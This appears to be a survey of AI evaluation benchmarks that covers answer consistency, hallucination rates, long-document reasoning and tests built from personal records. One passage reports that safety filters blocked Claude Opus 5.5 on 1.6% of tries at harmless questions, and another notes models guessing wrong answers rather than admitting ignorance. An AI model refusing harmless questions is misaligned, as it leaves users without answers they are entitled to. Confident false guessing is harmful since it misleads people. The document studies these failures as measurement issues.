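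Reusing existing problems and checking with AI can both save expert time. Bloom chose the Erdős problems from 652 existing ones, so nobody had to invent them or supply the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. The more basic objection is that a question can separate frontier models without being hard for experts.

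### Easy questions, many times over

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer elementary questions correctly every time. For one question, models have to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them.

The Google team wrote 321 such questions, keeping only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote four variants of each by changing names, the order of clauses or details of the picture, and put these through a similar filter with seven models, which left 315 complete families. Four people attempted each original question using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The team removed 64 families because fewer than three of the four people solved the original. An audit removed another 115, nearly half of the rest, for ambiguity, wrong answers,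 grading problems or variants that changed the task. This fits the concern that selecting questions models get wrong also selects faulty questions.

The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and 316 of the questions include images. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times, without tools, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the answers.

The consistency score for a question is the chance that four tries drawn from the six are all correct. If a model succeeds five times out of six, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the failure, so its score is one third. The family score is the product of the scores for its four questions, which is the chance of getting 16 correct answers out of 16. The table gives the results for half of the models, with 95% margins.

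| Model | Correct on one try (%) | Correct every time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 ± 1.5 | 92.4 ± 4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 ± 1.5 | 86.9 ± 5.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 ± 1.5 | 85.8 ± 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 ± 1.6 | 83.4 ± 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 ± 1.7 | 80.5 ± 6.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 ± 2.2 | 73.7 ± 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 ± 2.6 | 63.0 ± 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6 ± 3.3 | 41.6 ± 7.9 |
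| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 ± 4.4 | 18.6 ± 6.0 |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time. When one success in 16 tries was enough, the 18 models hardly differed, each solving at least 98.5% of the families.

The gaps widen because small differences in success rate compound over repeated tries. If a model succeeds with probability $p$ on each try and the tries are independent, it succeeds on all $k$ tries with probability $p^k$. Two models with success rates of 98% and 96% are 2 points apart on one try. With four tries they score 92.2% and 84.9%, a gap of about 7 points, and with 16 tries they score 72.4% and 52.0%, a gap of about 20 points. The gap peaks at about 25 points when $k$ is 34, then shrinks as both scores approach zero.

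The margins of error widen too, so a bigger gap isn't automatically better evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 on consistency, about four and a half times as much. But the two models' combined margin also grows, from 3.0 points to 8.7, so the gap grows by only about half relative to the margin. Consistency can still separate models that one try can't. Gemini 4 Carbon trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 2.2 points on one try, just inside their combined margin, and by 11.9 on consistency, well outside it. GPT-6.2 Sol remains too close to GPT-6.2 Astra to separate on either measure.

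A model's failures on repeated tries aren't independent. If they were, GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% would give a consistency score of about 70%, but it got 92.4% because it keeps failing the same few questions. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency comes from questions that a model failed six times out of six. The model is reliably wrong on those questions, so a low consistency score can reflect missing ability as well as erratic behaviour.

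### What the rewording adds

The top 12 models' family scores were only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than they would have been if failures on a family's four questions were unrelated. When one of these models failed any question in a family, it usually failed just one. Success on one version is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer the next one correctly.

Sensitivity to wording is only one explanation, because different models often fail the same variant. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. It received 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three questions combined. That variant may be harder, even though it passed the audit. People attempted only the original questions, so there are no human results to check this against.

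The test also doesn't show that people are more dependable than models. On the original questions in the final set, people were right 90.8% of the time, and at least one of the four people made a mistake on 50 of the 136 questions. Nobody asked the same person to answer all four versions of a question repeatedly.

The filter may also have affected the ranking. None of the 18 models was on the filtering panel, which had three Gemini models, three Claude models and one from OpenAI. If models from the same developer share blind spots, the filter would have kept more questions that suit OpenAI's models, which took five of the top eight places. The published results don't test this. The filter was fairly mild, though, since GPT-5.5, a panel member, still got 84.5% right on one try.

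Among the top models, the test mostly measures visual perception. Perception errors account for 73% of wrong answers, and the nine best models' scores span 27.8 points on the vision questions but 15.0 on the mathematical and symbolic ones. More reasoning helps far more with the mathematical and symbolic questions than with the vision questions. Increasing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high raised its consistency from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Reasoning effort can also change how the models rank. At low effort, Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% overall and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 74.3%.

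Some failures don't reflect a model's ability. Safety filters blocked Claude Opus 5.5 on 1.6% of tries, and one blocked try lowers the score of a whole family. If refusals and other missing answers counted as correct, its consistency would rise from 63.0% to 67.4%. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures because the questions are harmless. This makes sense for a user who needs an answer, but less sense for someone comparing reasoning.

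### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A right-or-wrong score treats a false answer and "I don't know" alike, although the false answer can do much more harm. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, counts them separately. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model didn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer:

$$H = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions}-\text{correct answers}}$$

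The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined, although the name suggests the share of all its answers that are false. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Another gets 80 right, gets 16 wrong and declines 4. Its rate is 16 out of 20, or 80%, even though it gives fewer false answers. A model that never declines has a rate of 100% unless it gets everything right, and one that always declines has a rate of 0%. The rate therefore needs to be read together with accuracy.

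Leading models differ widely on this measure. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate can also change sharply between successive models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly, so much of the change came from the model declining to guess more often. The later GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra.

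Declining to answer is much rarer on Humanity's First Exam, where only 4% of wrong answers avoided committing to anything definite. But Claude models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't label the correct answers, so the Claude models may hedge just as often when they are right.

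### Differences that need more than one answer

Short questions can still separate frontier models by how well they interpret images, how consistently they answer and how readily they guess. The hardest ones can also separate models by academic knowledge. But all of these questions test single answers to self-contained requests, and models can differ far more in other ways.

Short questions can miss large gains between successive models. OpenAI reported that the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 94.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, a gain that could be due to chance on a test of 198 questions. The score rose from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science. OpenAI chose which results to publish at launch, so the last two gains may be among the largest, but GPQA alone would still have shown almost no progress.

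*K-Bench* (2026), which uses people's real requests to scientific agents, likewise concludes that a short, self-contained set of prompts would have hidden the gaps it found. Models did all the grading and no person checked their scores, so the size of those gaps is uncertain.

Repeating a short question doesn't test how well a model handles a long task. Sixteen correct answers in a row show that the model rarely gets that question wrong, but in a long task each step depends on earlier ones, so errors can accumulate or the model can correct them. A short question also supplies everything the model needs, so it doesn't test whether the model can find the relevant fact among hundreds of pages.

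## Testing reasoning over long documents

### From one planted sentence to many

The simplest test of whether a model can find a fact in a long text is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester takes a long text, such as a collection of essays, inserts an unrelated sentence (the needle), and asks a question that only this sentence answers. A reply counts as correct if it gives the planted fact. The tester can check every part of the context window by moving the needle and lengthening the text.

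Recent models score almost perfectly, but the task is easier than it looks because the question and the needle usually share their key words, as Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) explains. In Chroma's version, the question is about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the needle is a sentence saying that the best writing tip the narrator received from a college classmate was to write every week. If nothing else in the text mentions a college classmate, an ordinary text search would find the right sentence. A model can also pass by matching words, so a high score doesn't show that it can do anything harder with the document.

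NoLiMa removes most of the words shared by the question and the sentence that answers it. In one item, the long text says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the model has to name the character who has been to Helsinki. The answer is a single name, so it is easy to mark, but the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma notes that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-and-needle pairs need outside knowledge like this, so a wrong answer may mean that the model missed the sentence or that it didn't know where the museum is.

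A test can also keep the shared words and add distractors, which are sentences on the same subject that don't answer the question. Chroma wrote four for the question about writing advice. One gives a college professor's best tip, and another gives the classmate's worst advice. The model must check every detail of the question against each candidate sentence. A judge model then decides whether the reply matches the needle.

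Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) tests whether a model can find the right reply among several that fit the question's wording equally well. The input is a long conversation in which a user makes nearly the same request several times, such as for a poem on one subject, and the model has to reproduce the reply to, say, the third request. Word matching isn't enough to find the right poem, because the model also has to track the order of the requests. OpenAI's public version scores how closely the model's text matches the original reply.

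In early 2026, AI Central's *The million token models* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MRCR at one million tokens and Gemini 26.3%, although both had advertised windows of that size. The newsletter reports these scores second-hand and doesn't give the number of repeated requests or the other settings. It also credits the test to Anthropic, while Chroma traces it to a paper by Google DeepMind researchers and a dataset from OpenAI. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but Anthropic's own results on another test also show large differences between models at this length.

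### Following links through a graph

In GraphWalks, which OpenAI published in 2025, the input is a long list of links between nodes. The nodes' names are meaningless strings of hexadecimal digits, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. In the "parents" task, the model lists every node that links to a given one. In the breadth-first search task, it starts at one node, follows all the links out of it, then all the links out of the nodes it reaches, and so on to a set depth.

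The score compares the model's list with the correct one:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the listed nodes that are correct and $R$ is the share of the correct nodes that the model listed. A model can't raise its score by listing everything, because $P$ would collapse.

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies the model), Anthropic reported that the model scored 80.0% on breadth-first search with inputs of 256,000 to one million tokens, compared with 38.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4% for GPT-5.4. The rise from under 40% led Epoch AI to suspect that this test design would soon be unable to tell frontier models apart.

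Anthropic had changed the test in two ways. It told the model explicitly to list only nodes at exactly the given depth, and it gave full marks for an empty list when no nodes qualified, where the published scoring gives zero. Such changes can affect scores a lot. Suppose A links to B and C, and B links to D. Only D is exactly two steps from A. A model that interprets the task as listing everything within two steps will answer B, C and D, which gives $P = 1/3$, $R = 1$ and a score of 0.5, even though it followed every link correctly. Anthropic scored its earlier Claude models with the same corrections, so the comparison with Opus 4.6 is fairly sound. It took other developers' figures from published results, so GPT-5.4's score may not include the corrections. Outsiders couldn't repeat the Mythos test through the public interface, because half of the problems exceeded its limit of one million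 tokens.

On the parents task, Mythos Preview scored 97.7% at the same lengths. That task takes a single pass through the list, while each step of a breadth-first search depends on the one before. The model's remaining errors therefore seem to come less from the input's length than from having to use it repeatedly.

GraphWalks still left some room for improvement in June. Claude Mythos 5 scored 79.4 on the one-million-token search problems and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.1, according to the blog Agentpedia, which relayed figures from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5. At 256,000 tokens, the models scored 91.1 and 85.9. The gap between them was about 11 points on the longer problems, about twice the gap on the shorter ones.

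### Combining facts from several documents

AA-LCR, from Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions about sets of real documents, such as company reports, legal texts or submissions to a government consultation. The sets average about 100,000 tokens each. No document states the answer directly. The model might have to compare a financial measure across several annual reports, for example. A judge model then checks the final answer against the key.

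Artificial Analysis (2025) hired more than a dozen undergraduates to write and check the questions. The writers had to produce questions that three weaker models got wrong, and they could test drafts on those models. They had no access to frontier models, so the questions were not selected to be hard for any particular one. People who tried the questions with the same documents typically got 40% to 60% right on their first attempt, but at least one person answered each question correctly.

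When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-LCR* in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the best score, 69.3%, and the weakest model scored 14.0%. The current leaders on v1.1 are Kimi K3 with 88.7%, Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. With 100 questions and scores this high, a gap must be about 9 points to be statistically significant by the usual formula, so the test can't rank these three.

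Some of the rise in scores since 2025 may come from repairs to the test. Artificial Analysis replaced the judge model in August and also corrected 16 answer keys in version 1.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A model that answered every question correctly could have lost up to 16 points on the original version, so the old and new scores aren't directly comparable. Human checks before launch had missed these problems. The firm has since dropped AA-LCR from its overall index.

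The index still includes GDP.pdf, a set of 100 professional tasks from the company Surge AI based on 4,592 pages of text, tables and charts. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task, and a model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion for that task. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a top score of 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra, followed by 28.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. The scores are low partly because of this strict rule. A model that met each of 13 criteria 90% of the time, independently, would pass only about 25% of tasks.

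### Using the whole text

Some questions depend on nearly every page of a document, so finding one passage isn't enough to answer them. To reconstruct the course of an illness from a patient's file, for example, a model has to collect events from many entries, put them in order and notice what is missing.

MLCR-AA has 60 questions about realistic but invented medical cases of roughly 25,000 to 64,000 tokens. The questions cover topics such as chronology, causes and treatment patterns. Three judge models compare each answer with the case record and an expert's answer. To pass, an answer must be complete and must not contradict the record.

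In Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* results, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, 43.9%. The inputs are much shorter than AA-LCR's, but the best score is only half as high. Stricter marking explains some of that difference, but the results also show that a test doesn't need a huge input to leave models room to improve.

Models fail in different ways on these questions, which a single pass rate would hide. GPT-6.2 Sol was accurate in 98.9% of its answers but isn't among the three models with the highest pass rates, so it must have left out a lot. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave complete answers most often, 64.8% of the time, but only 41.7% of its answers passed. Roughly 23% therefore covered everything but failed for another reason, mostly because they contradicted the record. Fable 5.2's 2.2-point lead over Sonnet 5.5 is far too small to be reliable with 60 questions.

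### What length does on its own

Longer tests are often harder for reasons other than length. For example, a longer GraphWalks input contains a bigger graph, so the model has more links to follow. In *Context Rot*, Chroma kept the task the same and changed only the amount of surrounding text when testing 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3.

Chroma's main experiments extended the needle test. They used two haystacks, one of essays and one of AI research papers, and eight needles for each question, some closer to the question than others. Chroma measured this with five embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings. It also checked that neither haystack already contained an answer. It then tested each language model at eight input lengths, with the needle in 11 positions.

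Scores fell as the input grew, and they fell faster when the needle and the question were less similar. The better models could handle even the less similar pairs in short inputs, so the pairs themselves weren't too hard. The needle's position made no notable difference.

Even one distractor lowered the scores, four lowered them further, and the effect grew as the input got longer. When they failed, Claude models were more likely to say that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models often gave a confident wrong one.

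Chroma also shuffled the haystack's sentences at random, and all 18 models did better, even though the needle no longer interrupted an argument and so might have been harder to find. Chroma doesn't know why, but the result means that testers can't assume the filler has no effect on scores. Two needle tests of the same length may differ in difficulty because one uses coherent essays and the other uses unconnected sentences.

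In a separate experiment, the models had to copy a series of 25 to 10,000 words, all identical except one. Every model's accuracy fell as the series got longer, even though the task needs no reasoning. The output grew with the input, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a long input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied more accurately than newer Claude models up to its maximum output length.

Chroma's results are from July 2025, and all the models it tested are now several generations old, so the size of the effects probably doesn't carry over to current frontier models. The GraphWalks scores from June 2026 still fell as inputs got longer, but the graphs also got larger, so we can't tell from these scores how much of Chroma's effect remains. Chroma also works on retrieval software, which becomes more useful if models handle long inputs badly, but it published its code so that others could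 repeat the tests.

### Separating knowledge, reasoning and length

A model may get a question about a long document wrong for several reasons, or get it right without using the document. Testers can tell these cases apart by asking the same question under different conditions. The figures below are invented.

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Question without the documents | 20% | 5% |
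| Question with only the relevant passages | 90% | 65% |
| Question with all the documents | 62% | 62% |

Both models score 62% on the full test, but for different reasons. Model A answers 90% of the questions when it is given only the passages it needs, so it can do most of the reasoning, and it loses 28 points when it also has to find those passages. A good search tool might help it a lot. Model B loses only 3 points when it has to search the full documents, but it fails 35% of the questions even when it is given the right passages, so a longer context window wouldn't help it much.

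If $N$ is the score without documents, $P$ the score with only the relevant passages and $F$ the score with everything, the share of the passages' benefit that survives in the full text is

$$\frac{F-N}{P-N}$$

The ratio is 60% for Model A and 95% for Model B. It becomes unstable when $P$ is close to $N$, because the passages then add almost nothing to measure.

Asking the questions without the documents is a control that shows how many a model can answer from background knowledge or by guessing. This matters for AA-LCR because 63 of its 100 questions are about company documents, and public company reports may have been in the models' training data. The tester should ask for a best guess, because if a model declines to answer, the control will miss any questions it could have answered without the documents.

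Anthropic ran a similar check on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Without search tools or extended reasoning, Mythos Preview still answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. Some of those answers came after long written deductions, so they weren't simply memorised. Among the short responses, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. In a document test, testers can also change names or figures in the text so that a remembered answer is wrong.

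Chroma tested models on 306 questions from LongMemEval, a test about long chat histories, once with the full history and, as a control, once with only the relevant passages. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens and the relevant passages about 300. Every model did significantly better with the short version. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates it needed, although it did. Letting models reason before answering improved scores with both versions but didn't close the gap.

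Factors other than length contributed to that gap. The long histories sometimes contained distractors, and someone had already picked out the 300 tokens, so the model didn't have to search for them. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer when they were unsure, so it also reflects how willing they were to guess.

A tester can ask the same question at several lengths by keeping the relevant passages fixed and adding more filler. A steady fall in the score suggests that the added text is the cause, but the kind of filler also matters. In Latent List, a model works out the result of a fixed number of list operations in a computer program. Chroma reports that padding the program with operations that cancel out lowered models' scores more than padding it with print statements. A careful test would therefore use both unrelated and similar-looking filler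 at each length. If scores fall only with the similar-looking filler, the model is confusing passages and can probably handle the length itself.

### Should models be allowed to search?

A model with a text-search tool can solve the original needle test with one query, and a model that can run code can solve GraphWalks with a short program. Tools therefore defeat the purpose of these tests, which is to measure how well a model keeps track of what is in its context. But someone who needs an answer from a thousand pages doesn't care whether the model read them all or searched them. Searching can also be faster, since a model can take more than two minutes to start replying when its context window is full, according to AI Central.

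Anthropic ran GDP.pdf with and without tools for its June 2026 system card. Claude Mythos 5 met 72.7% of the criteria without tools and 87.6% with them, and Mythos Preview met 70.3% and 85.4%. Tools added about 15 points to each model's score, while the two models were only about 2 points apart in either condition, so comparing one model with tools to the other without them would mostly show the effect of the tools. The tools included Python and image cropping, so the gain isn't due to search alone. In the runs without tools, Anthropic also truncated any file too large to send in one request, which may have removed some of the evidence.

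The format of the documents can affect scores just as much. On OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about old US Treasury bulletins, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2% when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text, and 48.1% in tests by Databricks, where it had to read them as images. Artificial Analysis tries to limit such differences on GDP.pdf by extracting the text itself and sending it to every model, along with page images for those that accept them, and it doesn't allow tools.

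Agents make long-context results harder to interpret because they partly control what they read and how much of it stays in their context. The long-context section of Anthropic's September 2026 system card contains only ProgramBench, in which an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. Anthropic considers this a strong measure because the runs can fill the whole million-token window and resemble practical work. But a failure could come from weak programming or poor planning as easily as from losing track of earlier material. The test also hardly separates the three models Anthropic tested, which scored between 85.4% and 87.6%.

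The clearest way to compare models is to run the same questions with and without tools, and to give every model the same tools. The tools should search only the supplied documents, because a model with access to the open web could find a published summary of a company report and never open the report.

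## Building tests from a person's own records and conversations

People write messages, notes and calendar entries for themselves or for someone who already knows the background, so, unlike companies writing annual reports for strangers, they leave out most of what an outsider would need. A model given these records has to work out the missing information.

### Why personal records are hard to use

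One task in *CL-bench Life* (2026), a benchmark by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, gives the model a long group chat in which a book club plans a "fancy" dinner for November. The date and venue change along the way, the members' constraints conflict, and people mention only in passing whether they're coming. The model has to work out the final plan, who will be there, and whether the plan meets the group's stated wishes. The chat contains all the facts it needs, but they are scattered.

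Often the request gives no hint of which facts matter. In one item from P-ContextBench, the collection of invented people mentioned earlier, a user who feels fine this week asks whether to skip "the little pill" for a couple of days. Searching the user's records for "pill" may turn up nothing. Brown and colleagues give full marks only if the model recognises the medicine from indirect signs in the records and refuses to endorse skipping it.

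The amount of text seems to matter less. When Brown and colleagues increased the filler in their records from 1 to 2.5 tokens per token of evidence, average accuracy on their three hardest kinds of task fell from 51.2% to 50.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Decoy messages, which look relevant but concern someone else, had no significant effect either.

### Real chats, hand-made contexts and invented lives

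A test needs correct answers, which are hard to establish for real records. A person might not remember which restaurant they preferred last spring, and nobody else can say for certain. Benchmark makers therefore trade realism against knowing the answer, and they also have to weigh privacy and cost, which favor different choices.

Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built *AlpsBench* from 2,500 real dialogues of 6 to 249 turns, selected from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with AI models. A language model drafted a list of facts and preferences for each user, and human annotators checked it. Xiao and colleagues argue that generated dialogues are too uniform and state people's preferences too openly, while real users mostly reveal them indirectly.

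Only part of AlpsBench is real, though. GPT-5.2 wrote the later questions and the new conversations that test whether a model can update facts about a user. DeepSeek-V3.2 drafted the lists of facts and judged the answers. The benchmark also tested both models. DeepSeek-V3.2 came first at extracting facts, with 67.4% to GPT-5.2's 67.2%, and GPT-5.2 came first at updating them, with 77.9% to Gemini 3 Flash's 76.9%. Leads this small could easily come from a model's familiarity with its own phrasing.

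CL-bench Life uses records that people put together by hand from private sources, public sources and newly written material. This gives more control over the right answer and keeps chat models' writing patterns out of the text. But each context and its task took about 13 hours of expert work, or more than 5,000 hours for the whole benchmark.

Test designers who generate the records can write the answers first. For *PersonaBench*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent a small community of connected people and fill in a profile for each, with details that matched across profiles, so that colleagues shared an employer. GPT-4o then wrote conversations, chats with an AI assistant and purchase histories that revealed each profile a little at a time. The profiles serve as the answer key, no real person's privacy is at stake, and another community is easy to generate.

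But knowing the answer doesn't guarantee that the records contain it. When Tan and colleagues gave models exactly the documents that were supposed to contain the answers, the models recovered only 43% to 50% of the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo also did slightly better than GPT-4, and a test that favours a clearly weaker model is probably measuring something other than ability. Tan and colleagues suggest that some facts were too implicit for the models to recognise. But they also acknowledge occasional inconsistencies in the generated text, so it's equally possible that some of the documents didn't support the answer.

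Brown and colleagues guard against this by having a second model try to infer each hidden fact from its four or five pieces of evidence. They replaced 2,904 fragments that failed this check or gave the fact away. The check also limits how hard the test can be, because the benchmark can't include a fact that GPT-5.4 fails to infer from the right fragments, even if a stronger model could. Finding the fragments and combining several facts can still be hard.

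Some projects combine these methods. For *ASTRA-bench*, Xiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) generated each person's life as a series of events, then turned every event into the emails, calendar entries and messages it would leave behind. People wrote all 2,400-plus requests. This keeps the records consistent and the requests natural, although the histories cover only about two weeks.

### How DynamicMem builds fifteen months of a life

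*DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains a much longer history for each of ten invented people. The histories cover 15 months and 16 apps, and average 1,772 logged events and about 2.2 million tokens each, too many to fit in even a million-token context window.

They begin with a fixed description of the person, such as age, finances and personality, and add a profile that can change. The profile consists of attributes (what the person is or has), habits (what they regularly do) and preferences (what they tend to choose).

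A language model then simulates the person's life one quarter at a time. For each quarter, it writes a background, including the season and any major events, and proposes changes to the profile. It must state a cause for each change, and one cause can have several effects. In one winter quarter, a user who wants to relieve back pain buys home gym equipment, starts strength training in the basement three times a week and comes to prefer structured workouts.

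Next, the model must turn every change into at least one chain of events, so that the records contain evidence of it. For example, a consultant in Pittsburgh gets an environmental certification. Over two months, this leaves an email, a LinkedIn announcement and a WhatsApp message, but no entry in which the consultant explains their professional situation.

Finally, the model writes the app logs. Each simulated app tracks its own contents, so an item stays in the shopping cart until checkout, and a later entry can't refer to a message that doesn't exist. The logs also contain evidence of the parts of the profile that stay the same.

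Checking all this by hand is slow because any event could contradict any other. In a pilot, it took more than five hours per person. Xie and colleagues instead had a language model look for seven common kinds of error and pass uncertain cases to people. They also checked 190 event chains by hand and found 97% coherent. This is good evidence about consistency within a chain, but weaker evidence about contradictions between chains months apart.

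The test stops at the end of each of five quarters. A memory system, the software that stores and looks up past records for the model, receives only the logs up to that date, and its answers must fit the person as they are then. If someone changes their workout in autumn, the summer answer becomes wrong. The profiles contain 383 such changes.

There are two kinds of problem, 3,634 in all. In one, the model fills in the blanks in a form about the person's current situation. In the other, it has to do something useful, such as write a reminder, from a description of the moment that leaves out everything personal. A judge model scores each blank as

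$$s = 0.8\,C + 0.2\,\frac{D}{2}$$

where $C$ is 1 if the answer has the central fact and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is 0, 1 or 2 for the supporting detail. If a walk starts at 06:30 and the model answers 06:35, it gets $C = 1$, $D = 1$ and a score of 0.9.

The benchmark has more than 360 problems per person but covers only ten people, which is a small sample. If a system misunderstands one person early on, it can fail many related problems for the same reason.

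### CL-bench Life: every fact supplied, most tasks failed

CL-bench Life tests models without memory systems. Each of its 405 tasks comes with its own context, which averages 19,400 tokens and never exceeds 171,000, so a frontier model can read all of it. The contexts are divided equally among nine categories, ranging from private chats and personal notes to game logs and fitness records. About 60% of tasks also include earlier turns between the user and an assistant.

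After assembling a context and removing sensitive details, the annotators wrote a task that nobody could solve by looking up one passage. They then wrote between 2 and 40 yes-or-no criteria for each task's answer, 5,348 in total. A typical criterion states the expected content, such as the amount of gold each of ten players held five minutes into a game, so GPT-5.1 can grade an answer without seeing the context. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion. Supervisors inspected samples of the annotators' work in several rounds.

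The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | All tasks | Conversations | Notes and revisions | Activity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 19.3 | 22.2 | 15.8 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.0 | 21.7 | 16.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.9 | 18.8 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Hy3 preview | 15.7 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 14.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 15.5 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 14.6 |
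| Kimi K2.5 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 11.4 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 12.4 | 13.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 11.9 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.5 | 12.3 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

These were leading models in spring 2026, and newer ones may well do better. By the usual formula, a gap near the top has to exceed about 5 points to show a clear lead, so GPT-5.4 is clearly ahead of Kimi K2.5 and every model below it, but not of the four models between them.

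As on GDP.pdf, the all-or-nothing rule keeps scores low. If an answer needs to meet only about 60% of its criteria, GPT-5.4 passes roughly 77% of tasks. The models rank in much the same order under this looser rule. Even a careful person might miss one of 13 criteria, so the highest attainable score may be well below 100%.

Models usually fail because they misunderstand relevant material they have read. Between 76% and 84% of each model's failed answers misused something in the context, while 35% to 45% left out something relevant (one answer can do both). Refusals were rare. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to find the largest recurring waste of money in four months of bank statements. It correctly picked convenience stores but got the monthly totals wrong and misclassified cash withdrawals.

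In group chats, the most common problem was confusion about people's roles. In one example, a woman had created a Slack channel and written its rules, but a colleague made the final decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook her for the senior member of the team. Fitness and other self-tracking records were the hardest material, with a best score of 10.4%. In one task, the model has to compare workouts from before and after an injury to decide whether someone is still recovering or has stopped improving, because no single entry would show this.

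In a control run without the contexts, GPT-5.4 solved 1.7% of the tasks, which shows that the answers depend on the records. Context length explains little of the difficulty, since GPT-5.4 did best, at 23.1%, on contexts of more than 32,000 tokens.

### When a remembered fact has to change an action

A correct description of a person is useful only if an assistant acts on it. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 56 invented users and more than 2,000 preferences, such as avoiding spicy food because of a stomach condition. The agent uses 66 tools to order deliveries, book local services and arrange travel. It has to infer the preferences from earlier conversations, orders, searches and reviews, some of which are irrelevant or misleading. The preferences also change between tasks.

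Chen and colleagues report that most models did worse when they relied on memory, which in this experiment replaced the history rather than adding to it. The agent could read every past interaction in the "full context" condition, but in the memory conditions it saw only what the memory system returned. One memory system let the agent decide what to write down and keep. The other stored the records and retrieved those most similar to the current request.

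Of the 27 model configurations in the results, most did worse with retrieval (17 worse, 10 better), but not with agent-written memory (13 worse, 14 better). Eight of the changes with agent-written memory were of one point or less. The pattern depends on how strong the model was to begin with, as this selection of average success rates shows.

| Model | Full history (%) | Agent-written memory (%) | Retrieval (%) |
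|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.3 | 45.4 | 43.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.2 | 44.9 | 43.0 |
| GPT-5 | 44.1 | 42.1 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.1 | 37.8 | 32.0 |
| o4-mini | 21.0 | 27.0 | 26.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14.0 | 23.1 | 20.5 |

When either memory system replaced the full history, the six best configurations all lost points, while the weakest gained. This is probably because a summary helps a model that can't cope with a long history but removes details that a better model would have used. We can't tell from this experiment how a model would perform with both the full history and a memory system.

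Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5 by 6.2 points when both read the person's full history, but by 2.0 when both depend on the same retrieval system. The choice of memory system can also matter more than the choice of model. *AutoPersona* (Zhuang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems on VitaBench 2.0, with GPT-5-mini carrying out every task. The paper's own system, which adds a small model trained to pick out relevant preferences, completed 42.5% of tasks, 11.2 points more than the next best. Comparing one model that reads the full history with another that uses a memory product therefore can't show which model is better.

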